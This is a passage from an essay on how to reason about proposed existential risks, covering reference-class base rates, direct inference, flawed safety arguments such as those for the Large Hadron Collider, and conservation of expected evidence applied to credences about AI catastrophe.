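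Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* estimates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but warns that such averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is about 2.1%, although neither possibility is close to that. For a single decision made today, 2.1% is still the right probability to use, but the distribution also shows that almost all of the risk comes from the less likely possibility.

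A range made from reference classes isn't a confidence interval, because its ends depend on which classes somebody thought to include, and adding another class can widen it but never narrow it.

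## What does the share for a class tell us about one of its members?

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class and a share must still apply that share to a particular risk. Patients face the same difficulty. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk is different for each woman. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid suggests that the figure came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks "of up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, the figure described a group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctor was right to treat it as her own risk.

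If a share *r* of a class has some property, and all we know about a case is that it belongs to the class, then our credence that the case has the property should be *r*. Philosophers call this step direct inference, and the argument from failed alarms depends on it.

### When a member can borrow the share

Dawid notes that several theories of probability treat a risk figure like an expert's opinion. Someone who starts in ignorance and learns only that the risk is 10% should adopt 10%. But a woman with one of the mutations who also knows that her mother and two aunts had breast cancer before they were forty has more information, so the group's figure may be wrong for her.

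Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for a person if her credence in a pattern of results depends only on how many successes it contains, not on which cases succeed. Suppose someone seals descriptions of the 20 proposed risks from the register in numbered envelopes and tells a reader only that 2 of the risks are sound. She has no reason to think envelope 3 is more likely than envelope 17 to hold a sound risk, so she should give each a 10% chance.

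Exchangeability depends on what the reader knows, not on how similar the cases are, so the risks inside the envelopes can be as different as a famine and a nitrogen fire. Once she opens an envelope and reads "asteroid impact", she can consider evidence from craters and telescopes, and the envelopes are no longer exchangeable for her. Most people who argue about a new risk already know what is in the envelope. They can still use the 10%, but only after checking that nothing they have read bears on whether the mechanism is sound.

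A puzzle in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* shows how much the choice of class can change a probability. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former boy scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we treat him simply as an attendee, 10% if we treat him as a former scout, and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian.

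The figures show that Alfred paid, although the paper presents this as a case in which the classes conflict and no data exist for the narrowest one. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred can be that person. Each of the three percentages is a reasonable credence for someone who knows only that figure, but not for someone who knows all the figures.

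### How little 20 cases settle

Suppose the envelopes stay sealed and somebody adds a twenty-first. The obvious credence that it contains a sound risk is 10%, but this treats 20 cases as if they had revealed the exact rate at which people propose sound risks. A more careful reader treats the rate *s* as unknown and, as in Laplace's rule of succession, starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 2 sound risks and 18 unsound ones, she gives each value a weight in proportion to

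*s*² × (1 − *s*)¹⁸

The resulting curve is a Beta distribution, Beta(3, 19), where each number is one more than the corresponding count. Its mean, 3/(3 + 19) or 13.6%, is her credence that the twenty-first risk is sound.

The middle 95% of the curve puts the share of sound proposals between about 3% and 30%. Even a register of 200 proposals, 20 of them sound, would leave a range from about 7% to 15%. These ranges assume that the compiler judged every case correctly and did not choose cases for their fame, so the real uncertainty is larger.

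The starting assumption matters less than the width of the range. A reader who expected about one proposal in ten to be sound, as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases, would estimate 10% instead of 13.6%.

Only the mean matters for a single judgement about the next envelope, but the width affects how fast she should learn. If the twenty-first risk turns out to be sound, her credence for the twenty-second should rise from 13.6% to 4/23, or 17.4%. Someone certain that the rate was 13.6% would not change her credence.

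The range from 3% to 30% describes uncertainty about how often people propose sound risks, but it is easily mistaken for a statement about the single risk in the envelope, which is either sound or not. Dawid criticises Hart and colleagues for making this mistake in 2007, when they questioned tools for predicting violence. They imagined a card player who wins unless he draws a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, they said, he can be 95% certain of winning between 74% and 76% of the time, but for a single deal the range is 12% to 99%. Dawid replies that the success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, so the range describes nothing useful, and the player should be 75% confident of winning.

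### Averages and members

A share for a class limits the average credence that people should give to its members, but the individual credences can vary widely. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the 20 risks a 10% chance of being sound. A second forecaster, who has read the descriptions, gives 2 of them 91% and the other 18 just 1%. Both expect 2 sound risks:

20 × 0.10 = 2

2 × 0.91 + 18 × 0.01 = 2

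*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* defines a set of predictions as consistent with a class if their average matches the share observed in that class. By this definition, both forecasters' predictions are consistent with the register. A forecaster can therefore accept that 10% of proposed risks are sound and still give 91% to one particular risk, as long as she gives most of the others very little.

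A low share of sound proposals in a class is an objection to somebody who finds every proposal convincing. A person who gave each of 20 proposed risks a 91% chance of being sound would expect about 18 of them to be sound. Anyone worried about a new risk can test her own judgment by writing down a credence for each risk on a list of old ones, based on how it would have looked at the time, and adding them up. If the total is 11 and only 2 proved sound, she is too easily persuaded, although the total doesn't show which of her current credences is too high.

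We can only tell which forecaster is better by looking at the risks they disagree about. Suppose the second forecaster named her two risks before critics had examined any of the 20. If critics later find that exactly those two are sound, that result is about 460 times as probable on her numbers as on the first forecaster's. If they refute both and find two others sound, that result is about 2,200 times as probable on the first forecaster's numbers as on hers.

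The 2025 paper proves a general version of this. If two models' predictions differ substantially in many cases, at least one model must be wrong about the average in some sizeable group where they differ, and data from that group will show which. But by the paper's rough calculation, getting two fairly good models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases could take 34,000 data points, and there will never be that many existential risks with known outcomes.

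Why earlier members failed also affects how much the share tells us about a new one. In the comments on taw's 2009 post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, one user argued that the science behind warnings about overpopulation, peak oil and overfishing had been largely right, since population rose and fish stocks collapsed, but that the forecasters had underestimated how well people would adapt. taw answered that mass suffering was the core of these predictions, and that even the predicted trends were often wrong, since population growth slowed and fish farming increased total production.

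If the first user is right, most of the failures came at the last step, where people had decades to find a substitute or change their habits. That record helps us judge the next slow shortage, but it helps much less with a danger that would leave nobody time to adapt, such as a fast pandemic, even if both are on the same list of failed and possible dooms.

### Evidence about the risk itself

When the reader opens the envelope, she can update the base rate on what she finds. For simplicity, suppose she starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the finding is 9 times as probable when the mechanism is sound as when it is unsound, the odds become 9 to 9, and her credence rises to 50%. If it is only a tenth as probable, the odds become 1 to 90, and her credence falls to about 1.1%. To move from 10% to the second forecaster's 91% requires a likelihood ratio of 91, and to move to her 1% requires a ratio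 of 1/11.

These ratios are not enormous. The smell of smoke on the stairs in the earlier example had a ratio of 8, so a single good piece of evidence can matter more than the difference between base rates of 10% and 13.6%.

The hard part is obtaining evidence that justifies such a ratio. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recommend several ways to expose flaws in arguments about risk. One is to check whether the theory also predicts smaller, more common disasters, and whether these occur at the predicted rate. Other people can repeat the calculations or try to reach the same result from an independent theory. An institution can set up two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and the other to argue that the danger is real, and have them criticise each other in turn.

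To test an alarm, the second team would instead try to refute it. Suppose such teams refute 90% of unsound mechanisms but also wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. If the team fails to refute a mechanism, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the credence that the mechanism is sound from 10% to 50%. If the team refutes it, the ratio is 1/9 and the credence falls to 1.2%. If another team independently tries to refute the surviving mechanism and also fails, the combined ratio is 81 and the credence rises to 90%. But if that team borrows the previous team's assumptions, it will tend to miss the same flaws, so its agreement adds little evidence.

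A decisive calculation can justify a more extreme likelihood ratio. If a nitrogen fire could spread, a calculation as conservative as the Los Alamos one would rarely have indicated that it couldn't.

**How convincing an argument sounds** should usually change the probability much less. Its value as evidence depends on how often unsound arguments sound convincing too, though people tend to treat feeling convinced as strong evidence. If 80% of sound proposals and 60% of unsound ones seem convincing to an intelligent outsider, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, so seeming convincing raises a proposal's probability of being sound from 10% to only about 13%.

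For some lists the ratio is even closer to 1. If a compiler lists only proposals that serious people found convincing, then all 20 entries were convincing, including the 18 that failed. The 10% already reflects this, and a reader who raises her credence because the new proposal is convincing counts the same fact twice. To justify raising her credence, she would need to find the new proposal more convincing than informed people found the earlier ones at the time, which is hard to judge once she knows how those turned out.

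Experts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Ord and colleagues describe an influential argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was safe. It used rates of cosmic ray collisions in space and the observed number of exploding stars to put an upper limit on the chance that the machine would make dangerous strange matter. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the argument ignored observer selection. After they corrected for it, the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right that survivors can count their own survival as evidence, the original argument was better than Tegmark and Bostrom thought. Either way, specialists relied on the argument for years without examining one of its assumptions.

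An argument that would be easy to refute if it were wrong deserves more credit when nobody refutes it. A claim with stated quantities, such as the energy that a gas gains and loses, gives critics many more chances to find a mistake than a claim that rests on an analogy or a story. When nobody refutes the second kind of claim, that is weaker evidence that it is right, even if many people find it compelling.

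### Whether only one doom can happen

In another comment on taw's post, a user argued for low probabilities without counting any failures. If people predict many disasters and at most one happens, the user argued, then "we should expect any one scenario to be very improbable."

The arithmetic behind this is correct as far as it goes. If *n* disasters exclude one another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

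*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ* ≤ 1

Their average is therefore at most 1/*n*, which is 5% for 20 disasters. A single disaster can still have a higher probability. Only one horse can win a race with 20 runners, but the favourite may have a 60% chance, with the other 19 sharing the remaining 40%. To conclude that each disaster has at most a 5% chance, we would again need exchangeability, which means having no more reason to expect one disaster than another, as with lottery tickets.

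The rule does exclude some combinations of beliefs. No more than one of the disasters can have a probability above 50%, and no more than five can have 20% or more. A person who gives 30% each to extinction from nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI has made a mistake, because the total is 120%. But she could give each of them 20% without contradiction, for a total risk of 80%.

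The limit also falls as the list gets longer. Adding 80 religious prophecies to the 20 proposed risks lowers the highest possible average from 5% to 1%. Nothing about viruses or asteroids has changed, so the lower average can't be a reason to worry less about either.

Existential catastrophes may not exclude one another. Civilisation could collapse irreversibly before an asteroid kills the survivors, or a war could leave people unable to contain a pandemic. We can deal with cases like the first by counting only the earliest existential catastrophe, and with cases like the second by assigning each catastrophe to a main cause, though people may disagree about which cause that is.

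The argument also concerns which catastrophe happens, not which mechanisms are sound. Twenty mechanisms could all be capable of ending civilisation, even though at most one will do so first. The "at most one" claim therefore doesn't limit the share of proposed risks that withstand scrutiny, and it cannot support the first premise of the argument from failed alarms.

### How often reassurances are wrong

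So far the base rate has counted against alarms. Ord and colleagues apply a base rate to the opposite kind of claim. When experts report that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, they have estimated the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

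This has the same form as the earlier sum for a proposed risk, but here *A* is an argument for safety. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if the argument were flawed. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be by far the most likely explanation.

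To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of scientific papers. One study of a large biomedical database found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Its statistical model suggested a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flawed arguments is probably higher, though physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

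The paper "Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into three kinds. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

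Small chances of error add up over a long argument. The strange matter argument had about 30 steps, and its conclusion was that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of much smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Even if the argument behind that figure had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and disaster had only a one in a million chance in that case, the total probability would be about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times the quoted figure.

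The weak point of the method is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. In the worked example, setting this to one in a thousand accounts for three of the six orders of magnitude between certainty and one in a million, and no retraction rate supports that number. Ord and colleagues admit it is the hardest term to estimate.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a 2010 forum post, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He argues that if the model is flawed, it stops being evidence, and we return to what we would have believed without it, which is about 50% if we know nothing else about the election. This is his reply to the objection that a bug is as likely to make the model's figure too low as too high. An argument we trust 99% can therefore reduce a probability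 by a factor of 100 at most, however small the number it produces.

On this view, P(*X* | not *A*) should be close to our credence in *X* before we heard the reassurance. For a risk from the imagined register, that credence was 0.5%. A safety argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed would reduce it to about 1 in 200,000. So a complete estimate needs two base rates, one for flawed reassurances and one for sound alarms. Someone who starts with a lower credence in the alarm will also end with a lower credence.

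Even such small numbers can matter when the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues considered what it would take to keep the expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider below 1,000, with 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody could justify so low a figure without a further argument. The register's 0.5% would be about three times that limit.

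Further independent arguments are the best remedy. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Mangano argued that several physical theories imply any black holes would evaporate. If those theories were wrong, any lasting black holes would probably keep their electric charge, so some made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth. If that argument also failed, dense stars would have captured dangerous black holes and died much younger than the stars we observe. If each argument independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real chance is higher, because the arguments share some physics and came from the same two people.

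### The same rule for alarms and reassurances

Consistency requires us to allow for error in both directions. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument for a very low probability of catastrophe raise that probability, while doubts about an argument for a very high one reduce it. A critic who says that most alarms have been wrong, but accepts a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, applies the rule selectively. So does an activist who cites retraction rates against safety reports but never asks how often arguments for doom contain errors.

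The rule is the same, but its inputs may differ. The error rate for a published physics calculation need not equal the error rate for a prediction about society. The starting credence, which we return to if the argument is flawed, may also differ. For a reassurance, it is our credence after somebody raised the alarm, while for an alarm it is our credence before anybody did, which is close to zero for most mechanisms. So if an argument for alarm puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and 90% of such arguments are flawed, the probability is about 5%.

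A one in a thousand chance of error hardly changes a claimed probability of 50%, but it can raise a claimed probability of one in a billion many times over. A crude base rate is therefore more useful against extreme reassurances than against alarms. If Ord and colleagues overestimated the frequency of flaws by a factor of 100, their example would still give a probability more than ten times the report's figure. The argument from failed alarms is less tolerant of error because any mistake in the share carries over to its answer, and we cannot tell from 20 cases whether the share is 3% or 30%.

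One objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. That answer depends on somebody judging which mechanisms are plausible. The method therefore doesn't help us dismiss a far-fetched proposal for which somebody has at least described a mechanism.

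Another objection is that their own argument might be flawed. They accept this, but calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million brings the total to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

We can assign two alarms the same probability of being correct and still respond to them differently. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and other engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and argues that people should heed an alarm more readily when the possible disaster is larger. This is a claim about when to act, and it gives no reason to think that an alarm is more likely to be correct because it describes something terrible.

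Critics of such reasoning worry about "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody demands action on a tiny probability by claiming enormous stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't satisfy someone who argues from failed alarms, because that person doubts such claims are reliable. But governments and insurers routinely pay to avoid risks smaller than even the register's 0.5%.

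## How should belief be expected to change under further analysis?

Suppose most proposed risks lose credibility once critics study them. Someone who hears of a new one may have reason to lower her credence before critics study it, if her credence doesn't yet take this record into account. If it already does, expecting the new proposal to fail too gives her no reason to lower it again.

This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a coherent credence equals the average of the credences one expects to hold after new evidence, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives a short derivation. With *H* for a claim and *E* for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up,

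P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*)

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

The first line is true because *E* either turns up or doesn't, and the second follows from the definition of conditional probability. A person who follows Bayes' rule will hold the credence P(*H* | *E*) if *E* turns up and P(*H* | not *E*) if it doesn't, so the second line is the average of her possible future credences.

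Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, but also a good life, because witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. But if calm makes guilt more probable, fear has to make it less probable. A critic makes the same mistake if he treats an unfavorable review of a proposed risk as proof that the alarm was nonsense, and a favorable review as proof that the reviewers were alarmists.

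### A review that most proposals fail

Suppose someone gives a 10% credence to a mechanism being sound, and a panel is about to review it. The panel passes 90% of sound mechanisms and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 100 such proposals, we would expect these results:

| Verdict | Sound | Unsound | Total | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9 | 18 | 27 | 33% |
| Fail | 1 | 72 | 73 | 1.4% |

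There is a 73% chance that she will soon think much less of the proposal. But her average credence after the review is still 10%:

0.27 × 33.3% + 0.73 × 1.4% = 9% + 1% = 10%

Her credence falls more often than it rises, but by less each time. Each of the 73 failures lowers it by 8.6 percentage points, and each of the 27 passes raises it by 23.3 points, so the falls and the rises each total about 630 points. So "most proposals fall under scrutiny" can be true even though nobody should expect her credence to fall on average.

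If she lowers her credence that the proposal is sound to 1.4% before the review because she expects it to fail, her credence after the review will be too low whatever the verdict. If the panel fails the proposal and she updates again, her credence will fall to 0.2% because she has counted the same verdict twice. If the panel passes it, her credence will rise only to about 6%, although a third of the proposals that pass are sound.

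The record of verdicts doesn't directly supply the 10% either. In this example 27% of proposals pass, so someone who treated every pass as a sound mechanism would start almost three times too high. If she knows how often the panel makes mistakes, she can correct for them. With *s* for the share of sound mechanisms, the share that passes is 0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), which gives

*s* = (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 10%

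The critics of the imagined register passed only 2 of 20 proposals. This panel would pass about 4 of 20 even if every mechanism were unsound, so the critics were probably stricter.

### What the base rate does limit

The base rate matters most for the starting credence. If a person thinks a persuasive new proposal has a 40% chance of being sound and then learns that only 10% of equally persuasive ones were, she should lower her credence to about 10% without waiting for the panel.

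If she ignores the record and gives every such proposal 40%, her credences will fall on average. A pass will raise her credence to 75%, and a failure will lower it to 7.7%. She expects 48% of proposals to pass, but only 27% do, so her average after the reviews will be about 26%. She should therefore check whether she starts too high by looking at the average change over many proposals. The number of credences that fell is a poor guide, since most fall even for someone who starts with the right credence.

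The starting credence also limits how often large rises can happen. Let *p* be a person's credence now, and *q* the probability that it ever grows to *x* times its present size. Imagine that she stops updating the moment it does, or when the evidence runs out. In the first case her credence is at least *xp*, and in the second it is at least zero. Since the average must equal *p*,

*p* ≥ *q* × *xp*, so *q* ≤ 1/*x*

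A coherent person therefore expects at most a 50% chance that her credence will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Even temporary rises count toward these limits. In the review, a pass multiplies the credence by 3.33, so the chance of a pass can be at most 30%. The actual chance is 27%, which is below the limit because a failure leaves a credence of 1.4% instead of zero.

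Someone who gives each of 100 independent proposals a 10% credence should expect her credence to ever reach 50% for no more than about 20 of them. If it does for 40, she is probably too easily persuaded or started too low. The limit on decreases in credence is much looser. A credence of 10% can have up to a 91% chance of dropping to 1%, if it rises to 100% the rest of the time.

### Low credences and small rises

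In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the bound to people who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe. His example was a probability of 0.00002%, or one in five million, which he attributed to another philosopher, David Thorstad. Someone who holds that probability should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. Carlsmith doubted that many sceptics were so sure an impressive new AI system would not raise their estimates.

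He made a similar point about people who are waiting for academic approval. If there is a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish a paper supporting the concern within a few years, and that paper would raise a sceptic's credence to 1%, then her credence should already be at least 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that their credence will ever fall to 99%.

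In a 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. These figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they build it. On reflection, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would justify when he actually faced such machines. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. Someone with coherent beliefs who started at 5% would have given less than a 50% chance of ever making so large an increase. He allowed that new evidence might have justified the change, but he suspected that the 5% had just been wrong.

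A single large rise in a person's estimate doesn't prove that the person was incoherent. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports an estimate that had been 3.38% about a year earlier, and a coherent person could have assigned such a rise a probability of up to 19%.

People who think a claim is probably false should usually expect to become more sceptical, as in the review. But some should expect their credence to rise slightly most of the time. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, you will see a sign to that effect after a mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. With 80% probability, you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your credence will rise to 10%. With 20% probability, you will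 see the sign and your credence will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%.

So you can expect to become more worried even though you think, perhaps correctly, that you will survive, because you learn whether there is a waterfall before you learn how big it is. But the rise has to be small. If your probability of disaster has an 80% chance of rising, it can grow by a factor of at most 1.25, which is the increase from 8% to 10%.

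Some sceptical views of AI are like this, as Carlsmith pointed out. Someone may think that people will probably build very capable AI, that it will probably be safe, and that nobody can check whether it is beforehand. She should expect her worry to grow a little as the technology approaches and to shrink once it proves harmless. The same goes for any danger that depends on an invention, such as mirror bacteria. But if her credence in catastrophe jumps to 50% as soon as the technology arrives, she can't explain the jump this way, because she already expected the technology.

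### How much movement to expect

Coherence also constrains how far credences should be expected to move in either direction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty at credence *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent person, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

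The proof for one step is short. Write *p*′ for the credence after the evidence, and E for an average over the possible results. Because the average of *p*′ is *p*,

E[(*p*′ − *p*)²] = E[*p*′²] − *p*²

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p*′(1 − *p*′)] = E[*p*′²] − *p*²

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides must be equal. For the review, the expected squared movement is

0.27 × 0.233² + 0.73 × 0.086² ≈ 0.020

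and the expected reduction in uncertainty is

0.090 − (0.27 × 0.222 + 0.73 × 0.0135) ≈ 0.020

The equality also holds over any number of steps. Someone who starts at 10% and eventually learns the truth should expect the squared changes in their probability to add up to 0.09, whether the evidence arrives all at once or over decades. This review accounts for a little over a fifth of that total.

Much larger totals are possible but rare. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a person starts at 10% and updates rationally, her squared changes in belief have at most a 5% chance of adding up to more than 1.64. Eleven swings between 10% and 50% would add up to 1.76, so someone who changes her mind that often is probably reacting to something besides evidence.

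One person's beliefs can't fail the test by moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose he has a 50% chance of getting through the last 100 days without one. Each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning by less than a percentage point, and half the time it climbs steadily to 100%. The slow climb is justified because each day also carries a small chance of a drop to zero, though an observer could mistake it for stubbornness.

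The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how often people should change their minds. If a credence moves only in steps of one percentage point, each step adds 0.0001 to the total, so getting from 10% to certainty takes 900 steps on average. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa started from 50% and got 2,500 steps, or four to five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. A reader objected that the answer depends heavily on step size. With steps of ten points, the average would be only 25. If the only evidence is whether doom happens, and it is equally likely to come in any week of the decade, a typical week should change a 50% credence by about a tenth of a point. Kwa and the reader agreed that frequent small changes can be rational but advised against making a habit of them for their own sake.

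Real forecasters revise their beliefs too much on average. Augenblick and Rabin examined the beliefs of more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Small revisions don't seem to be the problem, since the most accurate participants in a four-year forecasting tournament made them frequently, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first judgement or make rare, large changes.

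### When a predictable change is a fault

Nobody should be able to predict that a coherent person's credence will change on average. Figures that look like credences but aren't can drift for reasons other than incoherence, and the right correction depends on the reason.

A published figure may reflect a reporting rule rather than the agency's credence. Suppose an agency reports a risk of zero until a mechanism passes review, and then reports a 33% chance that the mechanism is sound. For proposals like the one in the example, the agency's figure would rise from zero to 9% on average. That needn't be a fault, because the agency is reporting whether the evidence has met its standard. But readers would be wrong to take the zero as a credence, and the agency would be wrong to use it to decide whether to pay for precautions. Carlsmith thought some people made this mistake when they put a risk below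 one in a thousand just because no suitable journal had covered it.

Known biases can also make changes in belief predictable. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model people who give too little weight to what they believed before the latest evidence. In the extreme case, a person ignores her initial 10% credence and judges the panel's verdict as if she had started at 50%. A pass takes her to 82%, and even a failure takes her to 11%. On average, her credence rises from 10% to 30%, which anyone who knows about the bias can predict. She shouldn't raise her credence to 30% now, because the review wouldn't justify the increase.

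In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this holds for proposed risks, people probably make too much of each news story and too little of a decisive calculation. Someone who picks the most alarming of many proposed risks may well also start with too high a credence in it, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

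Some changes in belief are unavoidable because people have limited time to reason. Before the Los Alamos physicists compared the energy gains and losses of a nitrogen fire, they already knew much of the physics they needed, but not what followed from it. A perfect reasoner would have seen the answer at once, but for real people, finishing a calculation is much like receiving new evidence. A reader of Kwa's post suggested that a limited reasoner should correct for any pattern in her beliefs that she can find with the computing power she has, while patterns that take far more to find may persist. Someone with a faster computer could then predict how her beliefs would change, but that would not mean she had reasoned badly.

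Sometimes people haven't thought enough for their number to mean much. Carlsmith imagined asking someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. By the bound, a ten-billion-fold rise had at most a one in ten billion chance, but it would be silly to accuse her of ignoring evidence, because both figures just meant "practically impossible". He also reported Grace's suggestion that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time. Their worry may then rise and fall from day to day without anything new happening.

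Conservation also assumes that a person has given some credence to every possibility. *Update more slowly* points out that someone who updates among several hypotheses assumes the correct one is on her list. When biologists first described the danger from mirror bacteria, most people had no earlier credence in it to update. A careful person can reserve some probability for dangers nobody has thought of. If she had reserved 5% and gives a newly described danger 1%, she may reduce the reserve to 4% and leave her total unchanged. But discovering such a danger may show her that the reserve was too small, and she has no obvious way to calculate by how much.

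### Trusting one's future judgement

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed what he called the reflection principle. If a person supposes that she will later have credence *q* in a claim, her credence in it on that supposition should be *q* now:

P(*H* | my later credence in *H* is *q*) = *q*

Averaging over the possible values of *q* gives conservation of expected evidence again. But the principle is reasonable only if she trusts her later judgement. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone with a flying phobia who knows that a crash will seem much more probable to him once he is on the plane. He shouldn't raise his estimate while he is still at home. Similarly, someone about to hear an eloquent advocate for a new risk, with no critic present, may be able to predict that she will end up more worried. If the speech would worry her just as much even if the proposed mechanism were unsound,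 she should plan to discount that worry.

Deciding which judgement to trust is harder when the later one comes with better information. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if a future AI system proves frighteningly capable, but would say 50% on actually seeing one. She agrees now that, if such a system appears, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 at that point, but once the system appears she values it at $50, so by her own later judgement she loses $20. The bet shows that her two judgements conflict, but not which is better. Carlsmith usually sides with his later self, who has seen more, and would do the same if his later self were less afraid.

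Some philosophers doubt that people can always tell what evidence they have. Suppose a reader is 10% confident that a mechanism is sound, and a review will make it obvious if it is. If the mechanism is unsound, her evidence leaves both possibilities open, and she can't tell that this is all the evidence she has. She will go to 100% in the first case and stay at 10% in the second, so her expected credence after the review is 19%. If she could recognise the lack of an obvious result, she would treat it as evidence that the mechanism was unsound and drop to zero. *Updating for Externalists* discusses a proof that people in this position who follow the usual updating rule could design experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in whatever they liked. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts this view of evidence should give up the rule.

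### Whether to "just update all the way"

Some people who have watched others grow steadily more worried about AI tell them to notice the trend and "just update all the way". Yudkowsky expressed a similar impatience in a public post, writing that a slightly better reasoner spends her life watching others slowly move toward conclusions she reached years earlier, while her own beliefs wander at random.

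Gregory Lewis replied in May 2022 that rational forecasts often move in a predictable direction. His example was the French presidential election that year, with Emmanuel Macron at 60% in January. A forecaster who thinks Macron will probably win should also think that the next news will probably favour him. If good news would take her to 63% and bad news to 54%, she can coherently expect good news two-thirds of the time. She would be wrong to go straight to 100%, because she would then be certain of something that has a 40% chance of not happening.

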